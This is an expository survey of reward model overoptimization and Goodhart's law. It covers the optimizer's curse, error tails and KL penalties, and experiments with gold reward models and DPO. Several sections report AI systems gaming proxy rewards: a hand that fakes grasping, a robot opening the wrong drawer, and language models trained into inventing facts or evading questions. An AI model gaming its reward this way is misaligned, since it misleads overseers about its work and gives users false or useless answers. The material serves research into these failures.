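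The greedy choice can still be poor. In a constructed case with only four actions, it loses at least 0.1 on average, however many comparisons people make. A pessimistic method instead scores each policy by the lowest value it gets from any reward function that fits the data reasonably well, then chooses the policy with the highest score. In the same case, the upper bound on this method's loss shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of comparisons.

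Zhu and colleagues connect their result to the overoptimization that Gao and colleagues measured in language models. The theorem proves that greedy choice can fail this way, but it does not show that this failure caused the overoptimization in those models. Developers cannot apply the pessimistic method directly to a neural network, so they use approximations, such as keeping the new policy close to the original one.

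### The case against pessimism

A system that avoids poorly covered actions will also miss good ones. Suppose route C were really worth 30, but the drone's only flight on it had gone badly and given an estimate of 12. A greedy drone would still take C, while a pessimistic one would stay on A and get 20 less.

Xiao and colleagues show that this objection is serious. They consider a single choice among several options whose true values all lie between 0 and 1. The system has a fixed number of observations of each option. A pessimistic rule subtracts a multiple of 1/√n from each option's estimated value, where n is the number of observations of that option. An optimistic rule adds the same amount, and a greedy rule leaves the estimates unchanged. All three are minimax optimal up to a logarithmic factor, which means that no other rule could have a much smaller worst-case loss.

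The worst case depends on the option with the fewest observations. A pessimistic system may reject that option when it is the best one, an optimistic system may choose it when it is bad, and a greedy system can make either mistake. No rule is close to the best on every problem, because for any rule there are provably problems where some other minimax-optimal rule does better by an arbitrarily large factor.

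However, they find that pessimism does better on most problems when there are many options. Suppose the system has unlimited data on m out of k options, chosen at random, and one observation of each of the others. The chance that pessimism has a lower loss limit than optimism is at least

1 − m!(k − m)!/k!.

Pessimism has the advantage over optimism on 50% of problems when the data cover one option out of two well, and on 99.6% when they cover five out of ten well. Optimism has the advantage when the data cover the bad options and miss the good ones, which is unlikely if a reasonably competent person or program collected the data. In simulations of the actual losses, the share of problems on which pessimism beat both other rules also approached 100% as the number of options grew.

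One can also judge each rule by its loss relative to how hard it is to predict the best option's value. By this standard, pessimism is nearly optimal, while the greedy and optimistic rules can do arbitrarily badly. But it favours pessimism by design, because it counts large losses less when the data contain little information about the best option.

The worst-case result also treats missing an excellent option as just as bad as choosing a terrible one. For the drone, missing a good shortcut wastes some time, while taking a bad one may drop it into traffic. A possible harm much larger than the possible gain is a strong reason to prefer pessimism.

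A pessimistic system still needs a good measure of its own uncertainty. An uncertainty penalty that is too large can reverse the order of two correctly estimated actions, as in the earlier example, while one that is too small leaves overrated actions ranked highest.

Fujimoto and colleagues tried to measure uncertainty by training groups of four or ten neural networks on the expert's Hopper data. They then trained a policy to choose the actions for which the networks' value estimates differed least. The estimates became stable, but the policy still chose actions unlike the expert's and did worse than BCQ. Networks trained on the same data may produce similar estimates that are all far too high.

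## Does optimization seek out the largest errors?

Greedy choice favours options that the system overrates, not options with large errors as such. If a system underrates an option by 50, it makes a very large error but will probably never choose that option. An upward error may also be too small to change the choice. An option worth −10 that the system overrates by 5 still loses to an accurately estimated option worth 3.

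The claim that optimization seeks out error can mean three different things:

- The chosen option is overrated on average.
- Beyond some amount of optimization pressure, true value stops rising.
- Beyond some amount of optimization pressure, true value falls.

The optimizer's curse shows only that the chosen option is overrated; true value could still keep rising indefinitely with more optimization. If true value stops rising, further optimization is wasted. If it falls, a more powerful optimizer gets worse results from the same proxy, which is the main worry for safety. Experiments with language models have found both outcomes. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), the proxy reward climbed throughout training while the true reward stayed near zero. In *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), best-of-n accuracy on maths problems rose and then fell as n grew.

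### Goodhart's curse

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control, which is now known as Goodhart's law. For example, IBM once paid programmers for each line of code they wrote, which made the number of lines an even worse guide to useful work. *Goodhart's Curse*, an essay by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, combines this law with the optimizer's curse. Yudkowsky argues that a powerful AI optimizing a proxy for human values will, in effect, search for places where the proxy is higher than the true value. This can happen without any intent to deceive, because very high proxy values are unusually likely in those places.

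The argument has four premises:

1. Each option's estimate equals its true value plus an error.
2. The errors differ between options.
3. The search reaches options with large upward errors.
4. True value does not vary enough to outweigh those errors.

The equation is true by definition, since the error is the difference between the estimate and the true value. It is an assumption only if we also require the errors to be fixed before the system acts.

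The curse requires errors that differ between options, because an equal error on every option changes no choice. But even errors that differ do no harm if the estimate always rises with true value. For example, if the estimate is the square root of the true value, an option worth 100 is underrated by 90 and an option worth 4 by only 2, but the system still ranks them correctly.

Whether a search reaches badly overrated options depends on how many options it covers and how it finds them. Yudkowsky expects the problem to grow as AI becomes more capable, because a wider search can find smaller loopholes. He adds that the problem can arise even if a system doesn't list its options one by one. If it improves a plan in small steps based on estimates of what would make the plan better, it also follows the errors in those estimates.

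Whether true value outweighs the errors is the hardest premise to settle. Yudkowsky acknowledges that nobody had convincingly stated the exact conditions for the curse, and gives a counterexample in which the proxy and the true value are normally distributed and positively correlated. In that case, the option with the highest proxy value is worse than it looks, but it is still the best choice and probably very good.

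Yudkowsky considers an AI trained to produce smiles as a proxy for happiness. It might fill space with microscopic smiley faces, which involve no happiness. An AI that maximized real human happiness would still produce more smiles than usual, though far fewer than the maximum. Yudkowsky suggests that the curse applies when a proxy has many peaks and the highest is at an outcome with little true value.

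Learning more about the world removes only some of the errors. Suppose developers tell an AI to pursue whatever human brains most want. It starts with only a rough idea of what that is and treats people's objections as evidence, so it is cautious. Later it scans a brain and concludes that brains most want heroin. Its estimate of the stated target is now accurate and objections no longer change it, but the developers chose the wrong target.

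### Four ways for a proxy to fail

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four kinds of Goodhart effect, which raise doubts about different parts of this argument.

Regressional Goodhart is essentially the optimizer's curse. If a proxy equals the goal plus random noise, selecting for a high proxy also selects for high noise. This effect requires only that errors differ between options, and Manheim and Garrabrant say that no inexact measure can avoid it. In their simple model, where the noise is normal, the chosen option tends to fall short of its proxy score, but selecting harder does not make the outcome worse.

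Extremal Goodhart occurs when extreme proxy values arise in unusual situations where the normal relationship between the proxy and the true value fails. The search may then reach options whose value the proxy greatly overestimates. The relationship can fail because the proxy is too simple, like a straight line fitted to a short stretch of a curve, or because the relationship itself changes. For example, wind speed depends on height differently near the ground than above the lowest layer of the atmosphere.

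Causal Goodhart occurs when acting on a proxy breaks its connection to the goal. For example, wind measurements may correctly identify the best site for a windmill, but building many windmills there slows the wind. The construction itself creates the error, which violates the assumption that each option has a fixed error.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, simulated this kind of effect with a program that recommends content to a user whose tastes drift towards whatever it has already shown. The proxy score was accurate about the user's original taste but overstated its persistence by a factor of ten. Across 100,000 settings of the program, the proxy and true scores had a correlation of 0.8. The highest true score was 56,539, but the setting with the highest proxy score had a true score of 986.

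Adversarial Goodhart occurs when other people or systems respond to the measure. In a well-known story that may not be true, British authorities in India paid for dead cobras, so people bred cobras and killed them for the money. Adversaries create large errors in the options likely to be selected, so there is little reason to expect true value to outweigh those errors.

### When errors are independent of true value

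If true values and errors are independent and normally distributed, the answer is exact. For every unit by which an option's proxy exceeds the average, its expected true value exceeds the average by

Var(value) / (Var(value) + Var(error)),

where Var is the variance. This is the same fraction as the weight w in the Bayesian correction for the optimizer's curse. It is always positive, so true value never falls as selection becomes stronger.

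Suppose the errors have three times the standard deviation of the true values, so the fraction is 1/10. Measured in standard deviations of the true values, the best-looking of 10 options has a proxy about 4.9 above average and a true value about 0.5 above average. The best-looking of 1,000 options has a proxy about 10.2 above average and a true value about 1.0 above average. Ninety percent of the apparent gain is error in both cases, but the real gain still doubles when the number of options rises from 10 to 1,000.

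El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that the correlation between proxy and true value among the top-scoring options shrinks towards zero in this case, though extremely slowly. Majka and El-Mhamdi call the effect benign in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) because the average true value of those options keeps rising. A proxy can be good at separating the best options from the rest even when it is almost useless for ranking them against each other.

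The result changes if extreme errors are more common than in a normal distribution. El-Mhamdi and Hoang consider options whose true values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The table uses this setup with three kinds of independent error. Each has a standard deviation of 0.087, so the proxy's correlation with true value is 0.96 in every column. The power-law errors are at least 0.1, and the chance that one exceeds x is (0.1/x)³.

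| Options selected by proxy | Average true value, normal error | Exponential error | Power-law error |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Top 8% | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Top 1 in 2,700 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.67 |
| Top 1 in 89,000 | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.56 |
| Top 1 in 850,000 | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.53 |

These proxies would look almost the same to a developer who tested them on ordinary options or used them to pick the top 8%. Under stronger selection, the true value of the selected options keeps rising if the errors are normally distributed, levels off if they are exponential, and falls almost back to its starting point if they follow a power law.

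The result depends on how much a higher true value helps an option pass a very high threshold. Suppose the threshold is 10. An option worth 1 needs an error of at least 9 to pass, and an option worth 0 needs an error of at least 10. With power-law errors, the better option is only about 1.4 times as likely to pass, and this advantage shrinks as the threshold rises, so the selected options become almost a random sample. With exponential errors, the advantage is the same at every threshold above 1, so raising the threshold further does not change the mix of options that pass. With normal errors, the advantage grows without limit as the threshold rises.

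El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest a rule of thumb for errors with thick tails. If the proxy's correlation with true value is ρ, selecting a smaller share than √(1/ρ² − 1) may be counterproductive. At a correlation of 0.99, that minimum share is the top 14%. The rule is rough. For the power-law errors in the table, it gives 30%, but true value is highest when about the top 8% are selected.

True values can also have thick tails. If they follow a power law with a thicker tail than the errors, the options with the highest proxy values tend to be excellent. If the errors have a much thicker tail, true value eventually falls as selection gets stricter, but the selection may have to be very strict before this happens. In one of El-Mhamdi and Hoang's examples, true value began to fall only when roughly one option in four million was selected.

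### Heavy tails and KL divergence

Developers who train a language model against a reward model usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model. Training then maximizes

average reward − β × KL divergence,

where β sets the strength of the penalty. The hope is that a model which stays close to the original will produce outputs that the reward model can judge accurately.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that this can fail when the reward is heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of extreme values shrinks more slowly than any exponential. For any target average reward and any limit on KL divergence above zero, some policy then meets both.

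Suppose the chance that an output's reward exceeds t is 1/t³. Only one output in a billion then has a reward above 1,000. If a new policy produces such outputs 1% of the time and otherwise behaves like the old one, the average reward rises by about 15 and the KL divergence is 0.15 nats. If it instead produces outputs with rewards above a million once in 100,000 times, the average reward rises by the same amount, but the divergence is only about 0.0003 nats. As the threshold rises, the reward grows faster than the penalty for making these outputs more common.

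If errors cause the heavy tail and the true values are light-tailed, the average true value of such a policy is close to that of the original model. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. The name refers to losing all the benefit of optimization, not to dangerous outputs. But a small KL divergence doesn't rule out danger. If the possible harms are also heavy-tailed, the same calculation shows that a tiny change in the policy can cause a large average loss.

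The theorem shows that such policies exist but doesn't show that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think that under a fixed penalty, reward and KL divergence will more likely both grow, and true value may then grow as well. They are more pessimistic about training that holds the KL divergence at a fixed level. Once the reward is very high, making the overrated outputs more extreme raises it further without increasing the divergence, and losing some quality elsewhere reduces reward only slightly.

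They also prove that selecting for an ever higher proxy raises the average true value without limit if the error is independent of true value, the error's tail shrinks faster than any exponential, and true value has no upper limit. They state a similar result for all light-tailed errors when a KL penalty is gradually weakened. With exponential errors, a borderline case, selection makes true value level off, as in the table, and a weak enough KL penalty leaves no optimal policy because the objective has no maximum.

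Limiting the reward to a fixed range would prevent this kind of failure but can introduce another error. Kwa and colleagues give the example of an AI that trades shares. Real profits and losses are heavy-tailed, so a capped reward would give the AI no incentive to keep a huge loss from growing.

### Measuring the tails

To see whether real reward models are heavy-tailed, Kwa and colleagues tested two open ones, a small model from OpenAssistant and a medium-sized model called Starling. They had each model score 30,000 sequences of random tokens (the word fragments that language models process), and had Starling score another 16,000 sequences written by a chatbot.

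The small model's scores for random text were roughly normally distributed, and so were Starling's scores for the chatbot's text. Starling's scores for random text were ambiguous, with one extreme value that could indicate a heavy tail. Kwa and colleagues consider the chatbot's text the better test because training doesn't start from a model that writes random tokens.

Sampling reveals little about very rare outputs, so the researchers also searched for sequences with unusually high scores. The highest-scoring one was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would require about 13.4 nats of KL divergence, more than best-of-60,000 sampling uses, and would raise the average reward by less than 0.03. The theorem about heavy tails requires the opposite, a large gain in reward for little KL divergence.

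These results suggest that catastrophic Goodhart is unlikely for the two models, but they are not conclusive. The search covered a tiny part of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences, and the measurements were of rewards, not errors. Kwa and colleagues argue that light-tailed rewards strongly suggest light-tailed errors, because heavy tails in the errors would stay hidden only if heavy tails in the true values cancelled them out.

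Light-tailed errors like those measured in the open models should not cause overoptimization if they are independent of true value. Yet Gao and colleagues at OpenAI found that true value fell as they optimized harder against their reward models. OpenAI's models may have had heavier-tailed errors than the open ones, or a better search may find heavy tails in the open ones too. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors are not independent of true value.

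### When bad options have the largest errors

Gans gives an example that involves no extreme numbers. A language model has three possible outputs.

| Output | Starting probability | True score | Proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The proxy ranks the two common outputs correctly, and its correlation with the true score is 0.88 across the model's usual outputs. The average true score starts at 0.743. With best-of-n, it rises to 0.84 at four draws because the system picks output 1 more often than output 2. By 19 draws it is below where it started, and with unlimited optimization it falls to 0.4 because the system always picks output 3.

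If the proxy score for output 3 were slightly lower, 0.61 instead of 0.64, unlimited optimization would always pick output 1, and the average true score would rise to 0.9. The error on output 3 would be almost as large as before, but no longer large enough to rank it first.

Even then, the error could slow training. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) analyses policy gradient methods, which train a model by making its better-rated outputs more likely. If a bad output's proxy is above the current average but below the best output's proxy, the model can stall near the bad output for some time. The starting average in Gans's example is 0.55, so output 3 would meet this condition with a proxy of 0.61.

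The normal case can also be extended to errors that depend on true value. Majka and El-Mhamdi show that each unit of proxy then brings

(a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

units of true value, where a is the variance of the true values, b is the variance of the errors and c is their covariance, which is negative when better options tend to have lower errors. They assume that a is larger than b, which guarantees that this fraction is positive.

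Without that assumption, true value can fall as the proxy rises. If a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, true value falls by 0.25 units for each unit increase in the proxy. But this proxy would be negatively correlated with true value from the start, so an ordinary test would expose it. If a = 4, b = 1 and c = −1.5, true value rises by 1.25 units for each unit increase in the proxy, and the top-rated options are underrated. The claim that the chosen option is overrated can therefore also fail if the proxy systematically underrates the best options.

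True value cannot rise first and fall later when values and errors are jointly normal, but it can under other kinds of dependence, even if every error is normally distributed and averages zero. Suppose true values are normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The system estimates most options exactly, but its errors have a standard deviation of 2 for options worth between −2 and −1, which make up about 14% of the total.

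| Options selected by proxy | Average true value |
|---|---|
| All | 0 |
| Top 17% | 1.26 |
| Top 3% | 1.57 |
| Top 1 in 300 | 0.53 |
| Top 1 in 1,800 | −0.97 |
| Top 1 in 9,500 | −1.26 |

The proxy's overall correlation with true value is 0.8, and selecting moderately on it mainly finds good options. But options with very high proxy values are more often bad ones with large errors, because an exactly estimated option can have a proxy value of 5 only if its true value is 5, which is extremely rare.

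Kwa and colleagues give a similar example, in which only options worth between −1 and 1 have errors. As the selection threshold rises, the average true value of the selected options tends to 1, not 0 as they say, because options worth nearly 1 need the smallest errors to pass. Their point still holds, because the errors are light-tailed and average zero at every true value, yet true value does not grow without limit.

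Stronger selection can even make the average true value of the selected options fall without limit. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case where this happens. True value has no lower limit, and the errors average zero and have the same variance at every true value, but worse options have errors with thicker tails. A developer who measured only the average and variance of the errors would not detect the problem.

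Thick tails matter less when errors depend this strongly on true value. Majka and El-Mhamdi study a case where large errors occur mainly on options with little true value, and find that true value falls faster when the errors have lighter tails. However, they compare the cases at the same proxy threshold, which selects a smaller share of the options when tails are lighter. If the same share is selected in each case, the difference disappears as that share approaches zero.

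One reason to expect bad options to have larger errors in practice is that people producing training data usually avoid disastrous actions, so the data cover those actions poorly. Kwa and colleagues suggest that outputs with high errors may also have features that raise the reward model's score but that people dislike. They say more research is needed to explain why outputs with high errors tend to be poor.

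### Does an agent have to search for high ratings?

The AI safety researcher Alex Turner objects that developers need not build agents that search for whatever a grader rates highest. *Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs* illustrates this with an agent that plans how to make diamonds. If the agent's goal is a high rating for its plan, a plan that fools the grader achieves it. The same plan would fail an agent whose goal is to make diamonds, so that agent has a reason to avoid looking for such plans if it can reflect on its own thinking.

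Turner also thinks that comparing every possible plan is a bad model of how intelligent agents think. He says he usually considers at most three plans, and that his decisions depend mostly on the habits and knowledge that suggest them. An agent that compared all plans would have to protect its judgment against the most misleading plans imaginable, which would be both wasteful and dangerous.

An agent that compares only a few plans may not reach the options with large upward errors. The optimizer's curse partly supports this objection, since a system that picks the best-looking of three equally good options overrates its choice much less than one that picks from a thousand. But an agent's three plans are not random. The process that suggested them has already selected them from many others, and its errors also affect how much the agent overrates its choice.

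One commenter replied that planning may be too useful to avoid. If developers cannot be persuaded to stop building systems that search for high-scoring plans, researchers will have to make those systems safe. Another commenter, Wei Dai, argued that an AI that does not maximize would lose in fair competition with one that does. Turner thought the non-maximizer would win, because full maximization wastes effort.

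Wei Dai also pointed out that people plan in roughly the way Turner describes and still fall for scams, cults and extreme ideologies. Dai added that to be as capable as a whole society, an AI might have to search as much as a society does, and might come across dangerous ideas as often. Turner replied that many of these errors come from other people trying to deceive, but accepted that dangerous thoughts might be more common than he had assumed. He maintained that an agent that occasionally stumbles on an error is much safer than one with an incentive to find errors.

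That difference matters only if developers can give an agent the right goal. If training rewards pictures of diamonds by mistake, the agent may pursue pictures, and its plans can go wrong even without a grader. Turner's objection also concerns only how a trained agent makes decisions, not how developers train it or choose among its outputs. It therefore doesn't defend best-of-n, which picks whatever the grader rates highest, or training against a reward model, which moves the agent toward outputs that the reward model rates highly.

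### When each claim holds

The chosen option is overrated on average whenever estimates are unbiased and the system might not pick the best option. This claim requires the weakest conditions, but it can fail if the best options are systematically underrated.

Whether the true value of the selected options keeps rising, levels off, or falls as optimization increases depends on which options have the extreme errors. If errors are normally distributed and independent of true value, true value keeps rising until the system runs out of better options. With independent exponential errors, it levels off. A fall requires a stronger condition, such as independent errors with much thicker tails than the true values, or errors that are largest on bad options. Only errors that are largest on bad options can make the selected options worse on average than options picked at random, because independent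 errors give a bad option no advantage over a good one.

A real system may never come near those limits. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) lists four ways true value can change as optimization becomes stronger: it can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. El-Mhamdi and Hoang warn that their numerical results may be unreliable, but their simulations suggest that for some kinds of error, true value may even rise, fall and rise again. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves, under its own assumptions, that a proxy which leads a sufficiently capable agent to catastrophe can still be useful to a less capable one.

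When the number of options is finite, unlimited optimization always ends with the top-rated option, so the final result depends only on that option's true value. In Gans's example, the model produced one output 2% of the time, and the proxy's rating of that output determined whether the final score was 0.9 or 0.4. A test on 20 outputs sampled from the model would miss that output about two times in three.

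## Evidence from learned reward models

To test whether optimizing against a real reward model keeps improving outputs, stops improving them or makes them worse, researchers would need to know the true value of a huge number of outputs at many levels of optimization. Collecting that many human judgments is expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a second reward model in place of people.

### A gold model in place of people

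Researchers used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from OpenAI's earlier work on human preferences as a "gold" model, treating its scores as true value. A language model wrote pairs of answers to a broad range of instructions, and the gold model labelled the answer it scored higher as the better one. The researchers trained proxy reward models on these labels, optimized language models against the proxies, and checked the results with the gold model.

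The researchers made 100,000 comparisons and set aside a tenth for testing. The proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, so the largest was half the size of the gold model. The researchers left out two even smaller proxies that did barely better than chance.

As optimization became stronger, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. One test question was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The table shows some of the answers that best-of-n picked using a 12-million-parameter proxy.

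| n | Answer | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A confused passage about mussels and clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 1,000 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 10,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

Results for single questions are erratic like this, and the smooth rise and fall appears only in averages over many questions. The gold model also scored the pothole above the sponge, the usual answer to the riddle, so its scores are imperfect too.

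### The two curves

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized model and the original one. Gao and colleagues found that the average gain in gold score closely follows

d(α − βd) for best-of-n, and

d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

The constants α and β depend on the proxy and the method. Roughly, α is how quickly the gold score rises at first, and β is how strongly overoptimization lowers it.

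The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at d = α/β, which is twice the distance and therefore four times the KL divergence. If the gold score peaks at 4 nats (about 150 samples), the gain disappears completely only at 16 nats (about 24 million samples). At 60,000 samples, about two-thirds of the peak gain would remain. In reinforcement learning, the gain disappears at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of the peak, but training can reach such distances much more easily than best-of-n sampling can.

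The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 samples, and it then predicted the results well when they ran the experiment with up to 60,000. The evidence for the reinforcement learning formula is weaker because they chose it after seeing all the data. That formula also implies an infinitely steep rise at the start, so it must be wrong there. They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy score, which is the only score a developer without a gold model can see.

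### What changes the curves

Larger proxies gave better results. In reinforcement learning, β fell smoothly as the proxy grew and α hardly changed, so the gold score peaked later and higher.

More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. A reward model that guesses at random has a test loss of 0.693. Training on 2,000 comparisons lowered this only to 0.686, and making four passes over the same comparisons lowered it to 0.684, with no improvement in the gold score. A single pass over 8,000 different comparisons gave a loss of 0.655 and substantially better results.

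Gao and colleagues found no sign that a more capable language model exploits a reward model's errors faster, though they compared only two sizes, 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger model started with a better gold score and gained less, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores.

Adding a KL penalty did not improve the gold score at any given KL divergence. The penalty made training settle at a smaller KL divergence, so its effect was like stopping early. It also raised the proxy score at a given KL divergence, which widened the gap between proxy and gold scores. The researchers warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

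The reinforcement learning formula can also be used to estimate how much fresh data would help. If developers split training into k stages and train a new reward model on new comparisons at each stage, the final gold score rises by βd log k. Going from one stage to two therefore helps as much as going from two to four. This calculation assumes that α and β stay the same across stages, which Gao and colleagues did not test.

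### What a gold model cannot show

The gold model stands in for the people who label the data, but those people can also misjudge whether a result is what they want. Gao and colleagues mention a robot hand that learned from human feedback to appear to grasp a ball without actually grasping it. A gold model trained on those judgments would probably have rewarded the same behavior. Its score would then have kept rising while the hand held nothing, so this kind of experiment can miss overoptimization entirely.

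The setup may also make proxies look more accurate than they would be in practice. The proxies and the gold model were all versions of GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, so they may have shared some errors. The gold model's labels were also perfectly consistent, while people disagree with each other and change their minds. Still, the problem is not limited to artificial judges, since in other experiments Gao and colleagues saw optimized models write very long answers even when people would have preferred short ones.

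### Training without a separate reward model

Developers can also skip the separate reward model and train a language model directly on human comparisons. The best-known method, direct preference optimization (DPO), raises the probability of preferred answers relative to rejected ones, so the language model acts as its own reward model. The implied reward of an answer is proportional to the logarithm of the ratio of its probability after training to its probability before.

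Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found the same rise and fall in models trained with DPO and two similar methods, IPO and SLiC. The models had 1 billion to 6.9 billion parameters and were trained to summarize Reddit posts. GPT-4 then compared each summary with a reference summary. When the constraint on KL divergence was loose, the models often did best after only a quarter of the training data and then got worse. The smallest model showed signs of overoptimization almost immediately, while the largest showed little or none with IPO.

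Gao's formula for reinforcement learning fitted these results well, but a quadratic in d, the form of the best-of-n curve, fitted about equally well. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence for the curve's general shape than for either exact formula.

This happens without a separate proxy to exploit because the comparisons don't determine how much probability goes to answers outside the data. Suppose there are three possible answers and the data contain two comparisons. One person preferred answer 1 to answer 2, and another preferred answer 2 to answer 1. If the original model gave both answers equal probability, DPO fits these data perfectly by keeping their probabilities equal. The fit is just as good if each gets 50% as if each gets almost none and nearly everything goes to answer 3, which nobody has judged. In a small artificial task, Rafailov and colleagues found that all three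 methods moved substantial probability to answers outside the data.

Testing how accurately a reward predicts human preferences may not expose the problem. Rafailov and colleagues found that, among models of the same size, there was no clear relationship between the implied reward's accuracy and the quality of the model's summaries.

### How far the data can support optimization

Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons help, but they had no clean formula for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derived one. In their theory, the true rewards of possible answers are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. Each answer is relevant to a given prompt with probability p. If a developer has M comparisons and allows a KL divergence of K, the average gain in true reward is at most

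σ√(2 × the smaller of K and log(1 + 2pM)).

The proof gives two separate limits. The first is that a policy using K nats can gain at most σ√(2K). Aouad and colleagues prove this by showing that the gain is at most K/t + tσ²/2 for every positive t, which equals σ√(2K) when t = √(2K)/σ. Best-of-n with perfect knowledge of normally distributed rewards roughly reaches this limit, because it uses about log n nats and the best of n rewards is about σ√(2 log n) above average.

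The second limit comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, and on average at most 2pM of those are relevant to the prompt. The data contain no information about the other answers, so the expected reward of each is the average. Even a developer who ranked all the compared answers perfectly could do no better than pick the best of about 2pM, which gives a gain of roughly σ√(2 log(2pM)).

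A developer can come close to the combined limit by picking about √(2M) answers and comparing every pair, which fully ranks this smaller set. The logarithm of √(2M) is half that of 2M, so when K and M are large, the gain is smaller than the upper limit by a factor of at most about √2.

More data therefore raise the limit very slowly. With 300,000 comparisons and p = 0.01, there are 6,000 relevant answers, and the gain is at most 4.17 standard deviations. Ten times as many comparisons raise this limit to 4.69. Doubling the 4.17 limit would take about 6,000⁴ relevant answers.

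The theory also suggests how far to optimize. K should grow in step with log(pM), so ten times as much data justifies about 2.3 more nats, or about ten times as many samples in best-of-n. The rule gives only the rate of growth, because nobody knows p for a real task.

The limit levels off as K increases but never falls. Aouad and colleagues use an ideal proxy that scores each answer by its expected true reward given the comparisons. Optimizing such a proxy harder cannot lower the average true reward, for the same reason that a correct Bayesian prior removes the expected disappointment. A fall must therefore come from a proxy that misuses the data, for example by extrapolating badly.

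To test the theory, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 billion to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, then applied best-of-n to 128 new prompts with up to 8,192 samples per prompt. For each amount of training data, they recorded the highest average gold score across all values of n.

With the smallest proxy, a straight line in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3% for a line in √M and 57.1% for a line in M. Across all proxy sizes, the line in √(log M) explained 97% to 99% when the labels always matched the gold scores, and about 95% to 96% when added random noise changed a third of the labels.

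These fits are strong evidence for slow growth but weaker evidence for the square root. A line in log M explained 99.0% of the variation with the smallest proxy, and when the labels were noisy it explained slightly more than √(log M) did. The larger proxies gave clearer support for the square root when the labels were not noisy. The fits also concern the height of the peak, not the KL divergence at which it occurs, so they do not directly test the rule for setting K. The researchers located each peak using gold scores, which a developer would not have.

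### When success and a fault grow together

An average score can improve while one kind of error becomes much more common. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, using a learned reward model called Robometer to score camera images of each attempt. For comparison, they also trained the robot on the simulator's record of whether it had opened the correct drawer.

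| Outcome | Before training | Trained on Robometer | Trained on the simulator's record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 17.2% | 27.4% | 31.1% |
| Wrong drawer | 14.1% | 25.0% | 15.7% |
| Other failure | 68.7% | 47.6% | 53.2% |

A developer who watched only the success rate would see steady improvement. If opening the wrong drawer is no worse than any other failure, training on Robometer did raise the robot's true value. But if the harm from opening it exceeds about 94% of the value of a success, the training lowered true value.

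The reward model also looked accurate in an ordinary test. It scored a randomly chosen success higher than a randomly chosen failure 85% of the time. But when the failure involved the wrong drawer, this dropped to 54%, barely better than chance. The overall figure was high because most failed attempts made little progress and were easy to recognize.

Luo and colleagues explain the result with a rule. Under gentle optimization, an outcome becomes more common if its average reward is higher than that of the outcomes it can replace. Before training, successes had an average reward of 0.64 and wrong-drawer attempts 0.61, while the average over all attempts was 0.32. Training therefore replaced ordinary failures with both successes and wrong-drawer attempts. The rule correctly predicted whether such errors would increase in all nine of their studies, and they made seven of those predictions before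 training.

In a second task, where the robot had to stack one of two cubes, the rate of stacking the wrong cube rose from 20% to 69% in the one arrangement the rule had flagged. The drawer problem also occurred on a physical robot arm, which opened the wrong drawer in 8.3% of trials before training on Robometer and 24.2% after, while its success rate rose from 10.8% to 17.5%.

In another version of the drawer experiment, training could only choose among 24 fixed patterns of random noise that steered the robot. Some of the highest-scoring patterns mostly led to the wrong drawer. Strong optimization settled on those patterns, and the success rate itself fell.

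### Learning to invent or to avoid answering

Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, found a similar pattern in text. They trained small language models against two reward models, one built on Qwen and the other on Llama, both open model families. Neither reward model could check facts. The Qwen one tended to give higher scores to confident details, and the Llama one to signs of diligence, such as lists of resources.

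The researchers then asked about 300 studies, laws, towns and other things that do not exist. They also asked ordinary factual questions.

| Language model | Invented details about nonexistent things | Left ordinary questions unanswered |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, before | 83% | 10% |
| Qwen, trained on the Qwen reward | 97% | 10% |
| Qwen, trained on the Llama reward | 17% | 67% |
| Llama, before | 95% | 21% |
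| Llama, trained on the Qwen reward | 100% | 10% |
| Llama, trained on the Llama reward | 30% | 98% |

Both reward models also overrated answers that agreed with a user's false suggestion. But they scored these answers about the same as correct ones, so the language models did not become more likely to agree. This fits Luo's rule that an error usually spreads if it raises the score, but need not spread if the reward model merely does not penalize it.

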